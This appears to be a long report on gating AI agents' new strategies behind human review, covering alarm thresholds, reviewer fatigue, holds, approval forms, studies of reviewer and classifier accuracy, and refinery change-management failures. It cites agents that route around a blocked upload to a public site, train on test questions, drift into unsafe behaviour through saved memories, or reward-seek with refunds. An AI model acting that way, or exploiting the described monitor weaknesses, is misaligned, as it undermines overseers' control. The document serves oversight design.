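A tight trigger flags even small departures from the approved baseline, while a loose one flags only large ones. The main argument for a tight trigger is that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. A needless review wastes 15 minutes, but an agent can repeat a missed strategy thousands of times, and some of the harm may be impossible to undo. The organisation also knows least about an agent when it is new, so it has little basis for ignoring small departures. OpenAI took this approach when it restored access to its long-running model, making the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and later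 adjusting it to interrupt less.

The argument for a loose trigger is about reviewers' attention as well as their time. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer using 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25, the reviewer would catch a dangerous action 70% of the time at the 40th review and only 20% of the time from the 65th.

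| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, showing the reviewer every action was less safe than showing them about two thirds. Harmless alarms reduced safety because they tired the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrived. Turan also placed one malicious action after a series of routine ones. When the trigger sent 88% of the routine actions to the reviewer, a series of 50 gave the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time until the series reached about 100 routine actions.

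These results follow from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. A decline is realistic, since Anthropic found that paid testers also became less careful in long sessions, but its size is a guess. Two thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, compared with one in 1,000 in the example above, so the percentages in the table don't apply to ordinary work. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. Before loosening the trigger, an organisation could reduce some of the fatigue by rotating its reviewers.

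The two arguments are more compatible than they seem, because both depend on how well the detector ranks cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison that illustrates this.

This 2026 paper cites two agent systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same overall reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day, the difference is 960 reviews a day. Improving the detector can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

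### Choosing by harm, cost and reversibility

Reviewing a case is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *R* + *D*.

Here *p* is the chance that the case is material, *q* is the chance that the reviewer recognises it, and *H* is the harm that a correct decision would prevent. *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time, and *D* is the cost of the delay, including the delay to other cases. If people can undo the change later, *H* is only the harm done in the meantime plus the cost of undoing it.

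Suppose *R* and *D* together come to €50 and reviewers recognise every material case. With both stages of the filter, they do about six reviews for each material case they catch, so each catch costs about €290. Using only the first stage adds 810 reviews a day and catches about one more material case, so that extra catch costs about €39,000. If reviewers recognised only half of the material cases, both costs per catch would double.

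Suppose one in 20 of the travel agent's pairs of separate tickets leads to a missed connection and a new fare of €400. The expected cost is €20 a trip, which doesn't seem worth a review. But if the agent would book 200 such trips before anybody noticed, the expected harm is €4,000, which easily justifies the two-stage trigger but falls far short of justifying the first stage alone. When the warehouse agent starts using barcode scans to decide whether an aisle is empty, someone could die, and €39,000 could be a reasonable price. Forbidding any change to the safety sensors without approval would be cheaper still, because that rule needs no detector and raises few false alarms.

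Reversibility also determines how long a review may take. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long people can still undo an action without rising costs. If the wait is longer, human review does not work, however good the reviewer is. The organisation can then add reviewers, narrow the trigger, block that type of action outright, or block it unless someone approves.

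The comparison should use the long waits as well as the average. Suppose the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, which includes one working day for the reviewers. The travel agent could then book the two tickets immediately and have them checked later. With 48 alarms a day, a reviewer would almost always check the booking in time. With 54, about one booking in seven would pass the deadline before the review was complete, even though the mean delay would be only three and a half hours.

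An organisation can also let the trigger vary with the length of the review queue. Wang and Rachev prove that, in their model, the best threshold rises as the backlog grows, so that only riskier cases go to people. It falls when the AI becomes less reliable, even though this makes the queue longer. A faulty retraining can make the AI less reliable and increase the backlog at the same time, setting off more alarms just when reviewers most need to see them. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the length of each review, which should depend on the chance of an error and on how much the extra time would delay other cases.

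A threshold that rises on busy days makes sense for strategies that people can reverse. Irreversible strategies need a fixed threshold, because otherwise the agent's chance of getting a dangerous one past the trigger would depend on how busy the reviewers were. These strategies should also go to the front of the queue.

Another option, proposed in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), is to cap total review time, for example at 100 hours a week, so that reviewers don't have to rush. The cap applies to the time they actually spend, so it holds even if the software underestimates how long cases will take. But work beyond the cap piles up. If new cases need 110 hours a week, the backlog grows by ten hours every week, and after ten weeks a new case waits a full week.

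Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, every policy either lets through too much risk or lets the review queue grow forever. Changing the threshold can't fix this, so the organisation has to hire more reviewers, improve the detector or give the agent less work.

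## Pausing the agent and carrying out the review

When a trigger sends a new strategy to a reviewer, the agent is often in the middle of a task. The organisation needs to decide beforehand what the agent may do while it waits, which questions the reviewer must settle, and what happens if nobody answers.

### Three ways to hold an agent

The agent can stop, continue with a method in the approved baseline, or continue only with reversible steps. The table applies these options to two earlier examples: the travel agent's separate tickets and the warehouse agent's use of barcode scans instead of aisle sensors.

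| During the review | Travel agent | Warehouse agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Books nothing for this trip | Sends no forklifts into the aisles | Fares may rise and shelves may run empty |
| Continue by an approved method | Buys a single ticket | Keeps using the sensors | The organisation goes without the new strategy's benefits for now |
| Continue with reversible steps | Reserves both tickets with free cancellation | Compares scans with sensor readings but doesn't act on the scans | Someone has to know which steps are reversible, and for how long |

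Continuing with an approved method is usually the best choice when one exists. The company pays a higher fare for one trip, and the reviewer has no reason to hurry. But the method must come from the baseline, because an agent that finds its own alternative may choose something worse. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

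Sometimes the agent looks for a new strategy because the approved one has failed, for example when no airline sells one ticket for the whole journey. It then has to stop or take only reversible steps until a reviewer answers. If it takes reversible steps, the wait needs a deadline. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours and no reviewer has answered after 23, the agent should cancel. Some steps, such as emailing a client, are less reversible than they look, because the client may remember the message even after the agent retracts it.

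How disruptive a pause is depends largely on whether the work can resume where it left off. *Agent-MD* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long computer simulations of how clay loses water in drier air. A program with fixed rules runs each simulation in segments and decides after each one whether to continue, accept the result or ask for a review. It pauses if the rules can't settle the matter. In a test with five clays at three humidity levels, only one of the 15 simulations needed a review. The program had stopped it too early because it had wrongly counted steps from the previous humidity level. Once the count was corrected, the simulation resumed from its last saved point and finished without losing any work.

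The scope of the hold should depend on how the strategy arose. If the travel agent found it by search during one task, only that task has to wait. If the strategy is a stored skill, software can withhold the skill and let the agent continue its other work. A strategy that came from retraining may affect every task, so the safest hold is to restore the previous version of the agent until the review is over.

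### Work that makes a refusal useless

Suppose the travel agent waits for permission to buy the two tickets but keeps arranging the rest of the trip. It books a non-refundable hotel near the airport where the traveller changes planes, and it confirms a meeting time that only those flights allow. If the reviewer refuses the tickets, the company loses the hotel payment and has to move the meeting. The reviewer is therefore under pressure to approve the tickets, even though buying them is no safer than before.

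Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a refusal may arrive after other actions have already built on the disputed one. Stopping everything has the opposite fault, because one doubtful case then blocks unrelated, low-risk work. Jarmak recommends that every hold specify:

- what pauses, which could be one action, the whole run or every agent;
- what the system saves while it waits;
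- which later actions the agent may not take;
- which decision releases the hold;
- how the system rejects an approval that is out of date.

The third item is the hardest to write down. A practical test is whether someone would have to undo the step if the answer were no. The travel agent could keep checking the traveller's passport details, which any itinerary requires, but could not book the hotel. The clay simulations had a strict version of this rule. Each drier stage had to start from the previous stage's accepted result, so a disputed result could not affect the next stage.

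Approvals go out of date because conditions change during the wait. The reviewer may approve two tickets with five hours between flights, but by then the airline has sold those seats and the agent finds another pair with only 50 minutes between flights. The approval should therefore name the itinerary or the limits it must meet, the agent's version, and an expiry time. The review system that Sun and colleagues built for Codex reuses a completed review only while the evidence behind it stays the same.

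### When the reviewer fails or the agent keeps trying

An automated reviewer can crash, run out of time or return nonsense, so the hold needs a rule for when the review fails. In Agent-MD, the program can send a disputed case to a language model, with a file of evidence about what happened and why the program paused. The model can recommend a response from a short list, such as resuming, retrying a safe action or stopping. It can't edit files or start jobs, and software checks its answer before it takes effect. If the model is switched off, unavailable or too slow, or if it gives an invalid answer, the system records that a person must review the case.

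With this default, the hold stays in place if the reviewer breaks. However, an audit found that Jarmak's own approval queue let some actions go ahead without a person's approval when a component was missing.

Agent-MD never called the language model during the main run, so there is little evidence about the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues later gave the model the records of two past incidents without telling it how they had ended. It reached the same conclusions as the researchers both times, but they acknowledge that two cases are too few to establish its general accuracy.

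The classifier may also block an agent repeatedly, so Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 acceptable actions on average, so a session that reaches 20 probably deserves attention. Three blocks in a row are weaker evidence, because an agent that tries several routes to the same harmless goal could set off the same false alarm each time.

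An organisation could use a similar count for strategies. If the travel agent proposes three versions of the same disputed itinerary, it should stop proposing more, and the reviewer should receive all three as one case.

Reviewers can also fail to answer because they are ill, asleep or busy. The simplest rule is to name a deputy and treat silence as a refusal. If silence counted as approval, the most strategies would go unreviewed when queues were longest.

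### The review on one page

A chemical plant's change procedure can be used for an agent with little alteration. The form below is based on the five matters that OSHA requires employers to address. It adds a question at the start because no one has proposed the change, so the reviewer must first establish what it is. The entries are for the travel agent, and the figures are invented.

| Question | Entry |
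|---|---|
| What changed, and from what? | The approved strategy is to buy one ticket for the whole journey. The agent now wants to buy two tickets from unrelated airlines. The case on hold is a trip from Bilbao to Tallinn with 70 minutes to change planes in Munich. |
| Why does it work? | The two tickets cost €290, and a single ticket costs €410. The reviewer repeated the search and found the same fares. Separate tickets would have been cheaper for 36 of last month's 300 trips, by €95 on average. |
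| What could go wrong? | If the first flight is late, the second airline owes the traveller nothing. A new ticket costs about €400, and the traveller may have to spend the night at the airport. Travellers must also collect their luggage and check it in again, which on some routes requires a visa. |
| What are the limits on its use? | At least four hours between flights, a later flight the same day, hand luggage only, a saving of at least €100, and the traveller's consent. |
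| How long does the approval last? | 60 days or 40 bookings, whichever comes first. The agent then returns to single tickets unless someone renews the approval. |
| Who approves it? | The travel manager, whose budget pays for missed connections. She approves the strategy within these limits but refuses the Munich booking, because 70 minutes is too short. |

The travel manager has made two decisions, one about the strategy and one about the booking that triggered the review. If the form had offered only a single yes-or-no box, she would have had to either approve a risky booking or reject a strategy that can be useful within limits.

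She also didn't decide by average cost. At the one-in-20 failure rate assumed earlier, missed connections would cost an average of only €20 a trip, well below the €120 saved by the Munich booking. But the company would get the savings, while any traveller who missed the connection would have to spend the night at the airport.

Under "Why does it work?", the reviewer should enter something they have checked, not the agent's own explanation. Jarmak cites research in which explanations helped people judge an AI system's answer mainly when they made the answer easier to verify. The travel manager can repeat a fare search in a minute. The warehouse agent's reviewer could compare a week of barcode scans with the sensor readings and count how often the scans missed a worker.

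The limits should be conditions that software can check, so that most later bookings need no reviewer. Software can enforce a four-hour minimum between flights, whereas "Allow enough time to change planes" would leave the agent to decide how much time is enough. The traveller still has to consent each time, but this does not require the reviewer.

An approver needs more than seniority. Jarmak adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to stop or change the action, have access to the relevant evidence, be free to exercise judgement, and intend to do the job. The travel manager would fail the first condition if the agent could complete the booking before her refusal was read, and the third if she had to sign 80 forms in one morning.

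### How often people catch a dangerous command

A good form is of limited use if the people filling it in overlook the danger. In the largest recent test of human reviewers, described in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved.

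The testers refused 13.6% of the commands (143), and the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of them (937). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
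| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, so adding a second reviewer helped less than one would expect from the separate rates.

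People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This is a problem for Claude Code's fallback rule, because a user who takes over after 20 blocks may already have worked for hours and then has to approve single actions, the task the testers did badly. A summary of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier objected would probably help that user more than another series of prompts.

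Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed tools such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A review that depends on per-action prompts may therefore cover only some of the agent's work.

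Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

### How far to trust the comparison

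Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had a commercial reason to want a good result. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the testers may also have done worse than people reviewing their own agents would, because they were working in an artificial codebase where a deleted file would have had no real consequences for them. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

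The study also measured only how many dangerous commands each reviewer caught. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate for the same sessions. Anthropic's March test gives a false-alarm rate, but for a different set of actions. The classifier also did much worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

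People did much better in an independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were part of its task and seven that went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required.

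The higher figure is unsurprising, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's participants also saw plain descriptions of the assistant's actions instead of code, and their sessions lasted only about 11 minutes. Some of the misses were harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%.

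Yan's main experiment tested standing rules, and its result is relevant to the last three questions on the form. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant later asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond its task, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. Overall, the group with standing rules blocked only about 40% of these actions.

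The approval rates are hard to compare fairly, because each participant's rules determined which actions they saw and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the group with rules. Still, a rule of "ask me each time" clearly postpones a decision that the travel manager would have to make now if she set limits and an expiry date. If she wrote that rule on the form, she would face the same question at the next booking, probably with less time and less information.

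### What a rejected plan can show

Reviewing single commands is a poor way to review a strategy, because each step may look harmless. Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

This suggests that people engage more with a proposal at the level of strategy. A plan describes the goal and method in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has done much work. A user may see a few plans in a day but hundreds of prompts. A reviewer is therefore probably more likely to notice separate tickets in a one-page plan than in a list of purchases.

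However, a rejection rate does not measure how well people review. If 3% of prompts should be refused, a person who refuses exactly those 3% makes no mistakes. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as having left something out of the request, preferring another design or wanting a smaller change. Suppose ten of 100 plans contain a serious hazard. Users could reject 39 plans because they dislike the design and still approve all ten hazardous ones. People who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to check things than other users.

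Measuring how well people review strategies would require repeating the tester study with a hazard in the plan. Anthropic reports no such test, and the closest studies give reasons to be cautious.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a silent fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent faults and were still confident in their judgement. Some of those who missed a silent fault made only general checks, while others found evidence of the fault and misread it.

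A profitable new strategy is likely to resemble a silent fault, because the task succeeds and no error appears. In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues also heard how people check an AI system's work less after it does well. One person had examined the work closely at first, then stopped once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again only after the AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

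Presenting the agent's work more clearly may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

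This suggests that any one-page form, including the one above, may save the reviewer time and make the decision feel better founded without improving it. The entries most likely to help are those that require new evidence, such as a repeated search or a test of what happens when the first flight is late.

### When a reviewer changes an agent's strategy

Even a good decision matters only if the agent follows it. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose task was to train a small language model to do well on a test. In 1,338 runs, the agents nearly always kept their initial training strategy, changing it in only 74 of the 3,557 steps (2.1%) from one training experiment to the next. The study counted a different training algorithm, data source or sequence of stages as a change of strategy, but not an adjusted setting.

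In a smaller experiment with Claude Code, a person reviewed the agent's strategy before training began and could ask for revisions, giving reasons. For a test of competition mathematics, the agent proposed training the model on worked examples. The reviewer asked it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning instead. The agent did so, then found that the model could already write answers in the required format, so it skipped the preliminary training on examples.

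After that, the agent stuck to the new strategy as firmly as it would have to its own. It reached its best score early, then spent the remaining time adjusting settings and repeating attempts it had recorded as failures in its notes. A reviewer who picks a poor strategy therefore can't count on the agent to correct the mistake. Setting an expiry date on the reviewer's choice helps because a person then has to reconsider it.

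The omitted preliminary training also shows that an agent can alter an approved plan for sensible reasons. The omission needs another review if the reviewer relied on that training to prevent some fault, but not if the approval covered reinforcement learning with or without it.

Lim and colleagues also tried intervening later in a run. In each of three tests, they restarted a copy of a finished run from a point partway through and told it to switch to a particular alternative strategy. Each copy finished with a higher score than its original run, by up to 17.44 percentage points. When they told other copies only to reconsider their strategy, all of them kept it.

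A refusal should therefore name the method the agent must use instead. "Buy a single ticket" is likely to work better than "think again about the separate tickets". The refusal should also be worded as an instruction rather than advice. In another part of the study, a second AI agent reviewed the work and made suggestions, and the main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details but none of the 21 about strategy.

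This evidence comes from a single kind of work, and the researchers chose both when to step in and the alternative strategy. For the interventions, Lim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models gave less consistent results or trained on the test questions. Other agents may give up their strategies more readily. The researchers also intervened to raise a score, so their results don't show whether people can recognise an unsafe strategy.

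### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer who reads the agent's account first may simply agree with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to accept an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. One remedy is to make the reviewer commit to a view before reading the agent's account.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, used this order in a small study. They had built an AI tool that examines how agents improve themselves and proposes changes to the procedure. For example, it proposed that when several versions of an agent tie for the highest score, the procedure should choose the one that had got worse on the fewest tasks. Eight experts each reviewed four such proposals. They read about the existing rule and its problems, recorded which direction they would take, and only then saw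 the tool's proposal.

With eight experts and four proposals, there were 32 judgements on each question:

| Question | Favourable answers out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Did the expert's first choice match the tool's direction? | 24 |
| Did the evidence fully support the proposal? | 25 |
| Did the proposal largely address the problem? | 26 |
| Should it go forward to testing as written? | 27 |

Experts made 27 judgements in favour of testing, but only 24 first choices matched the proposal, so at least three times an expert endorsed a proposal after first preferring another direction. The argument may have convinced them, or the proposal may have swayed them for no good reason. Recording the first choice lets a colleague see such changes and ask about them. To find out whether it also improves decisions, the study would have needed a second group that saw the proposals straight away.

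The experts' approval turned out to be reasonable, since an agent-improvement system with all four changes did better than the original in every setting tested. But none of the four proposals was deliberately bad, so the study can't show whether the experts would have caught one that was. The experts also approved the changes only for testing, and Wang and colleagues caution that expert endorsement does not establish that a system is safe to deploy.

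There is better evidence for the general method. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people made decisions with help from an AI. Measures that made people think for themselves, such as having them give their own answer first, reduced but did not eliminate their reliance on wrong advice. Explanations did not reduce it. The most effective measures were the least popular, and they mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

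On the travel agent's form, the manager would see the itinerary and the approved baseline first, and write down what could go wrong before reading the agent's reasons. That might take her five minutes, and if she had to do it for every alarm, she would probably start entering the same sentence each time. It therefore makes sense to reserve this step for strategies that could cause serious or irreversible harm.

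## Updating the approved baseline and testing the gate

The travel manager's decisions have no lasting effect until someone changes the records and software that control the agent.

### What each decision changes

Once reviewers approve a strategy, someone adds it and its limits to the approved baseline, and the trigger stops flagging cases within those limits. The travel agent could then buy two tickets with five hours between flights without raising an alarm, but a pair with only three hours between them would still go to the manager. Without the new entry, the manager could get up to 36 alarms a month about a question she had already answered.

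Other people need to see the entry too. OSHA advises employers to keep copies of process changes where operating staff and hazard analysts can find them. At the travel company, the people who need access would include whoever takes calls from travellers who have missed a connection.

For a temporary approval, software has to count the days and bookings and withdraw the permission at the limit. OSHA also expects the change procedure to ensure that equipment and working methods return to their original state afterwards. An agent with a saved note about cheap separate tickets may not return to single tickets on its own, so someone should check its first bookings after the expiry date. If the manager is asked to renew the approval, 40 bookings without a missed connection would be weak evidence for doing so, because even if one in 20 such bookings failed, there would be a 13% chance of seeing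 no failures in 40.

How to enforce a refusal depends on where the strategy is stored. If the agent found it by search, a rule at the point of purchase can block it next time. If it is a stored skill, someone has to delete the skill, any notes based on it and any other skills that call it. If it is in the weights, the organisation can restore an earlier version or retrain the agent, but it should keep a blocking rule because retraining may not work fully. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, extra safety training raised a self-trained model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

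### Approvals that are too broad

The travel manager could have approved separate tickets by writing "The agent may combine tickets when this is cheaper." The table compares this entry with the limits she actually wrote.

| Later booking | Broad entry | Entry with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets, five hours between flights | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two tickets, 50 minutes between flights | No alarm | Alarm |
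| Three tickets from three unrelated airlines | No alarm | Alarm |
| Two tickets, five hours apart, with a change of airport across London | No alarm | No alarm |

The broad entry turns off the alarm for strategies that the manager never considered. Her limits catch two of them but miss the change of airport, because every example she saw used a single airport and she didn't think to require that. Software could store the features of the bookings she reviewed and flag any later booking that differs from all of them, even if it meets the written limits. This would cause some extra false alarms, which she could reduce by deliberately widening the entry.

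A detector that learns from normal runs can have the same problem. If someone adds the approved bookings to its training data, it may start to accept other bookings that resemble them. Whenever the organisation adds to the baseline, it should therefore replay the strategies that reviewers have refused and check that they still raise alarms.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* describes an agent that wrote a program to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify patients. An approval for "removing personal data" would have covered both uses, while an approval limited to customer records would have triggered human review of the medical use.

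### A reused approval at Torrance

Even a narrow approval can become unsafe if conditions change. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found an example at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, where an explosion occurred on 18 February 2015.

In 2012, staff at the refinery needed to enter a machine called an expander to find out why it wouldn't restart. Company policy normally required a solid metal disc in the pipe leading to it. Fitting one would have meant removing a section of pipe, so the engineers wrote a "variance", an approved departure from the policy. According to the CSB, the variance specified closed valves and a steam flow of at least 2,000 pounds an hour to keep flammable hydrocarbons away. The engineers had also discussed the need for a layer of catalyst, a powder used in the process, on top of one of the valves, but left this out of the variance.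 The job went well. A layer of catalyst did form, and steam flowed at about 7,000 pounds an hour.

When the expander failed again in 2015, a manager took the old variance to five other managers, one at a time, for approval. None of them considered whether the unit was still in the same condition. Six years of erosion had probably damaged the valve, which could no longer hold the catalyst. After staff reduced the steam flow, hydrocarbons reached a dust-removal device that was still switched on, and exploded.

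The variance recorded the settings but not all the conditions that had made them safe. A valve can be closed without any catalyst above it, and a given steam flow doesn't guarantee enough pressure to hold back the hydrocarbons. The CSB suggested measuring the catalyst level and the pressure difference directly.

An agent's baseline should likewise list the facts each approval depends on, and software should check those facts each time the agent relies on the approval. The travel manager allowed separate tickets partly because a later flight left the same day, but the airline may drop that flight from its winter timetable. If the warehouse had approved barcode scans because every worker carried a scanner, that approval would need to lapse when temporary staff arrived without one.

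The CSB also recommended that a team with varied expertise meet to discuss each proposed variance. According to its *Status Change Summary ExxonMobil (EM Torrance R1) CAA*, the team would include an hourly operations worker and a health and safety representative, and would refer the work to more senior managers if it could not agree. That would be excessive for plane tickets but reasonable for a change to the warehouse's safety sensors.

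### Trailers and start-ups at Texas City

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers beside a processing unit. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how the trailers came to be there.

BP required a management-of-change review for each trailer. In September 2004, staff started one for the first trailer, which they planned to remove the following April. The trailer would be within 350 feet of two processing units, so the checklist required a further analysis of the site. Nobody on the team knew how to do that analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in that November, although the review still had two unfinished actions and the unit's superintendent never approved it. In January and February 2005, BP placed nine more trailers in the same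 area without any review. Under its own instructions, BP should have assessed the cluster of trailers as one building, but nobody considered the total number of people at risk.

This suggests two checks for an agent. The hold has to block the new strategy until the approval is complete, because a form alone did not keep people out of the trailer. Software also has to count the uses of a limited approval across all copies of the agent. Otherwise, ten copies of the travel agent could each make 40 bookings under an approval meant for 40 in total.

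The refinery's start-up procedure told operators to fill a tower until the level gauge read 50%. In 15 of the 19 start-ups over five years, including the one that ended in the explosion, the liquid rose beyond the range of the gauge. Operators let it rise because they knew that too low a level could damage the furnace, but they were less aware of the danger of overfilling. Managers also let them skip written steps without a review. The refinery's computers recorded the levels, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they did not know about the deviations. Nobody investigated the 18 earlier start-ups, and managers certified the procedure every year as up to date.

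The operators had in effect adopted a new strategy without proposing it, and 18 start-ups without a disaster made it seem normal. In *Management of Change* (2001), the CSB had already advised companies to review operational deviations as well as planned changes. Similarly, someone should regularly compare an agent's ordinary, successful runs with the baseline, because storing every trajectory is of little use if nobody reads any of them.

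### Agents that rewrite their own memory and skills

An agent that updates itself can move away from its baseline between reviews. *Your Agent May Misevolve* measured this with a coding agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary coding tasks and saved the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% before these rounds to 54.4% with access to the saved strategies. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate to 66.9%.

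Changes to a workflow, the fixed sequence of steps an agent follows, can have a similar effect. After 20 rounds of automatic optimisation for coding performance, another agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless because it only produced three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. These tests measure refusal of harmful requests rather than new strategies in general, but they show that a reviewer can't judge an update just by reading it.

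The speed of the change also affects when to test. Models that retrained themselves became less safe gradually, but in a simulated customer-service job, an agent with a growing memory behaved steadily for about 50 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. A monthly test could miss such a change for weeks, so the agent should also be tested after each significant addition to its memory.

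Undoing an update can be harder than making it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini a new description of itself that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent then built up memories while simulated users rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original, more cautious description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's decisiveness on five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. It scored 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the changes and 5.4 after the partial reversal, so about two-thirds of the shift remained:

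(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This is a very small test. It also lacks a control in which the agent collected similar memories under its original description, so it can't show whether the new description had a lasting effect or whether the users' preferences alone would have made the agent more decisive. Either way, the agent's memories kept it from returning to its earlier behaviour. An organisation that refuses or withdraws a strategy should restore the agent's memory as well as its instructions, or at least remove everything the agent saved while using the strategy.

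New skills can also push out old ones. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes an agent with limited storage that gradually overwrote useful geometry skills after it moved on to number theory. If the travel agent lost an approved skill for checking visa rules, its bookings would become riskier even though no new strategy had appeared in its library. The baseline should therefore list the skills that must remain, and deleting one should count as a change.

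### Approving each update

Some designs require a person to approve skills before an agent can use them. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade that can propose a skill but can't install it. Software stores the proposal and shows the user every file it would create or change. If the user confirms, the software installs exactly that copy, but it rejects the proposal if the existing skill has changed in the meantime. Proposals also expire, and the user can restore the previous version of a skill.

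This prevents the agent from getting approval for one version and installing another, but it leaves some gaps. The agent's long-term memory can change without the user's confirmation, so a note that separate tickets are cheaper could influence later bookings without ever becoming a skill. The system keeps only one earlier version of each skill, which isn't enough if someone discovers a problem two updates later. The user confirms each skill and may know less about its risks than the travel manager would. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the approval mechanism works as designed, but not whether it makes the agent safer or more useful.

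*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a longer process, in which a new skill first has to pass tests in an isolated environment and then waits in a separate library until a person approves it for real work. Version control records who or what made each change and lets staff undo it. The guide also recommends regularly running the agent on a fixed set of tasks and reviewing recent skills if its performance falls. These runs would miss a strategy like separate tickets, which improves the agent's measured performance, so they should also check what the agent did.

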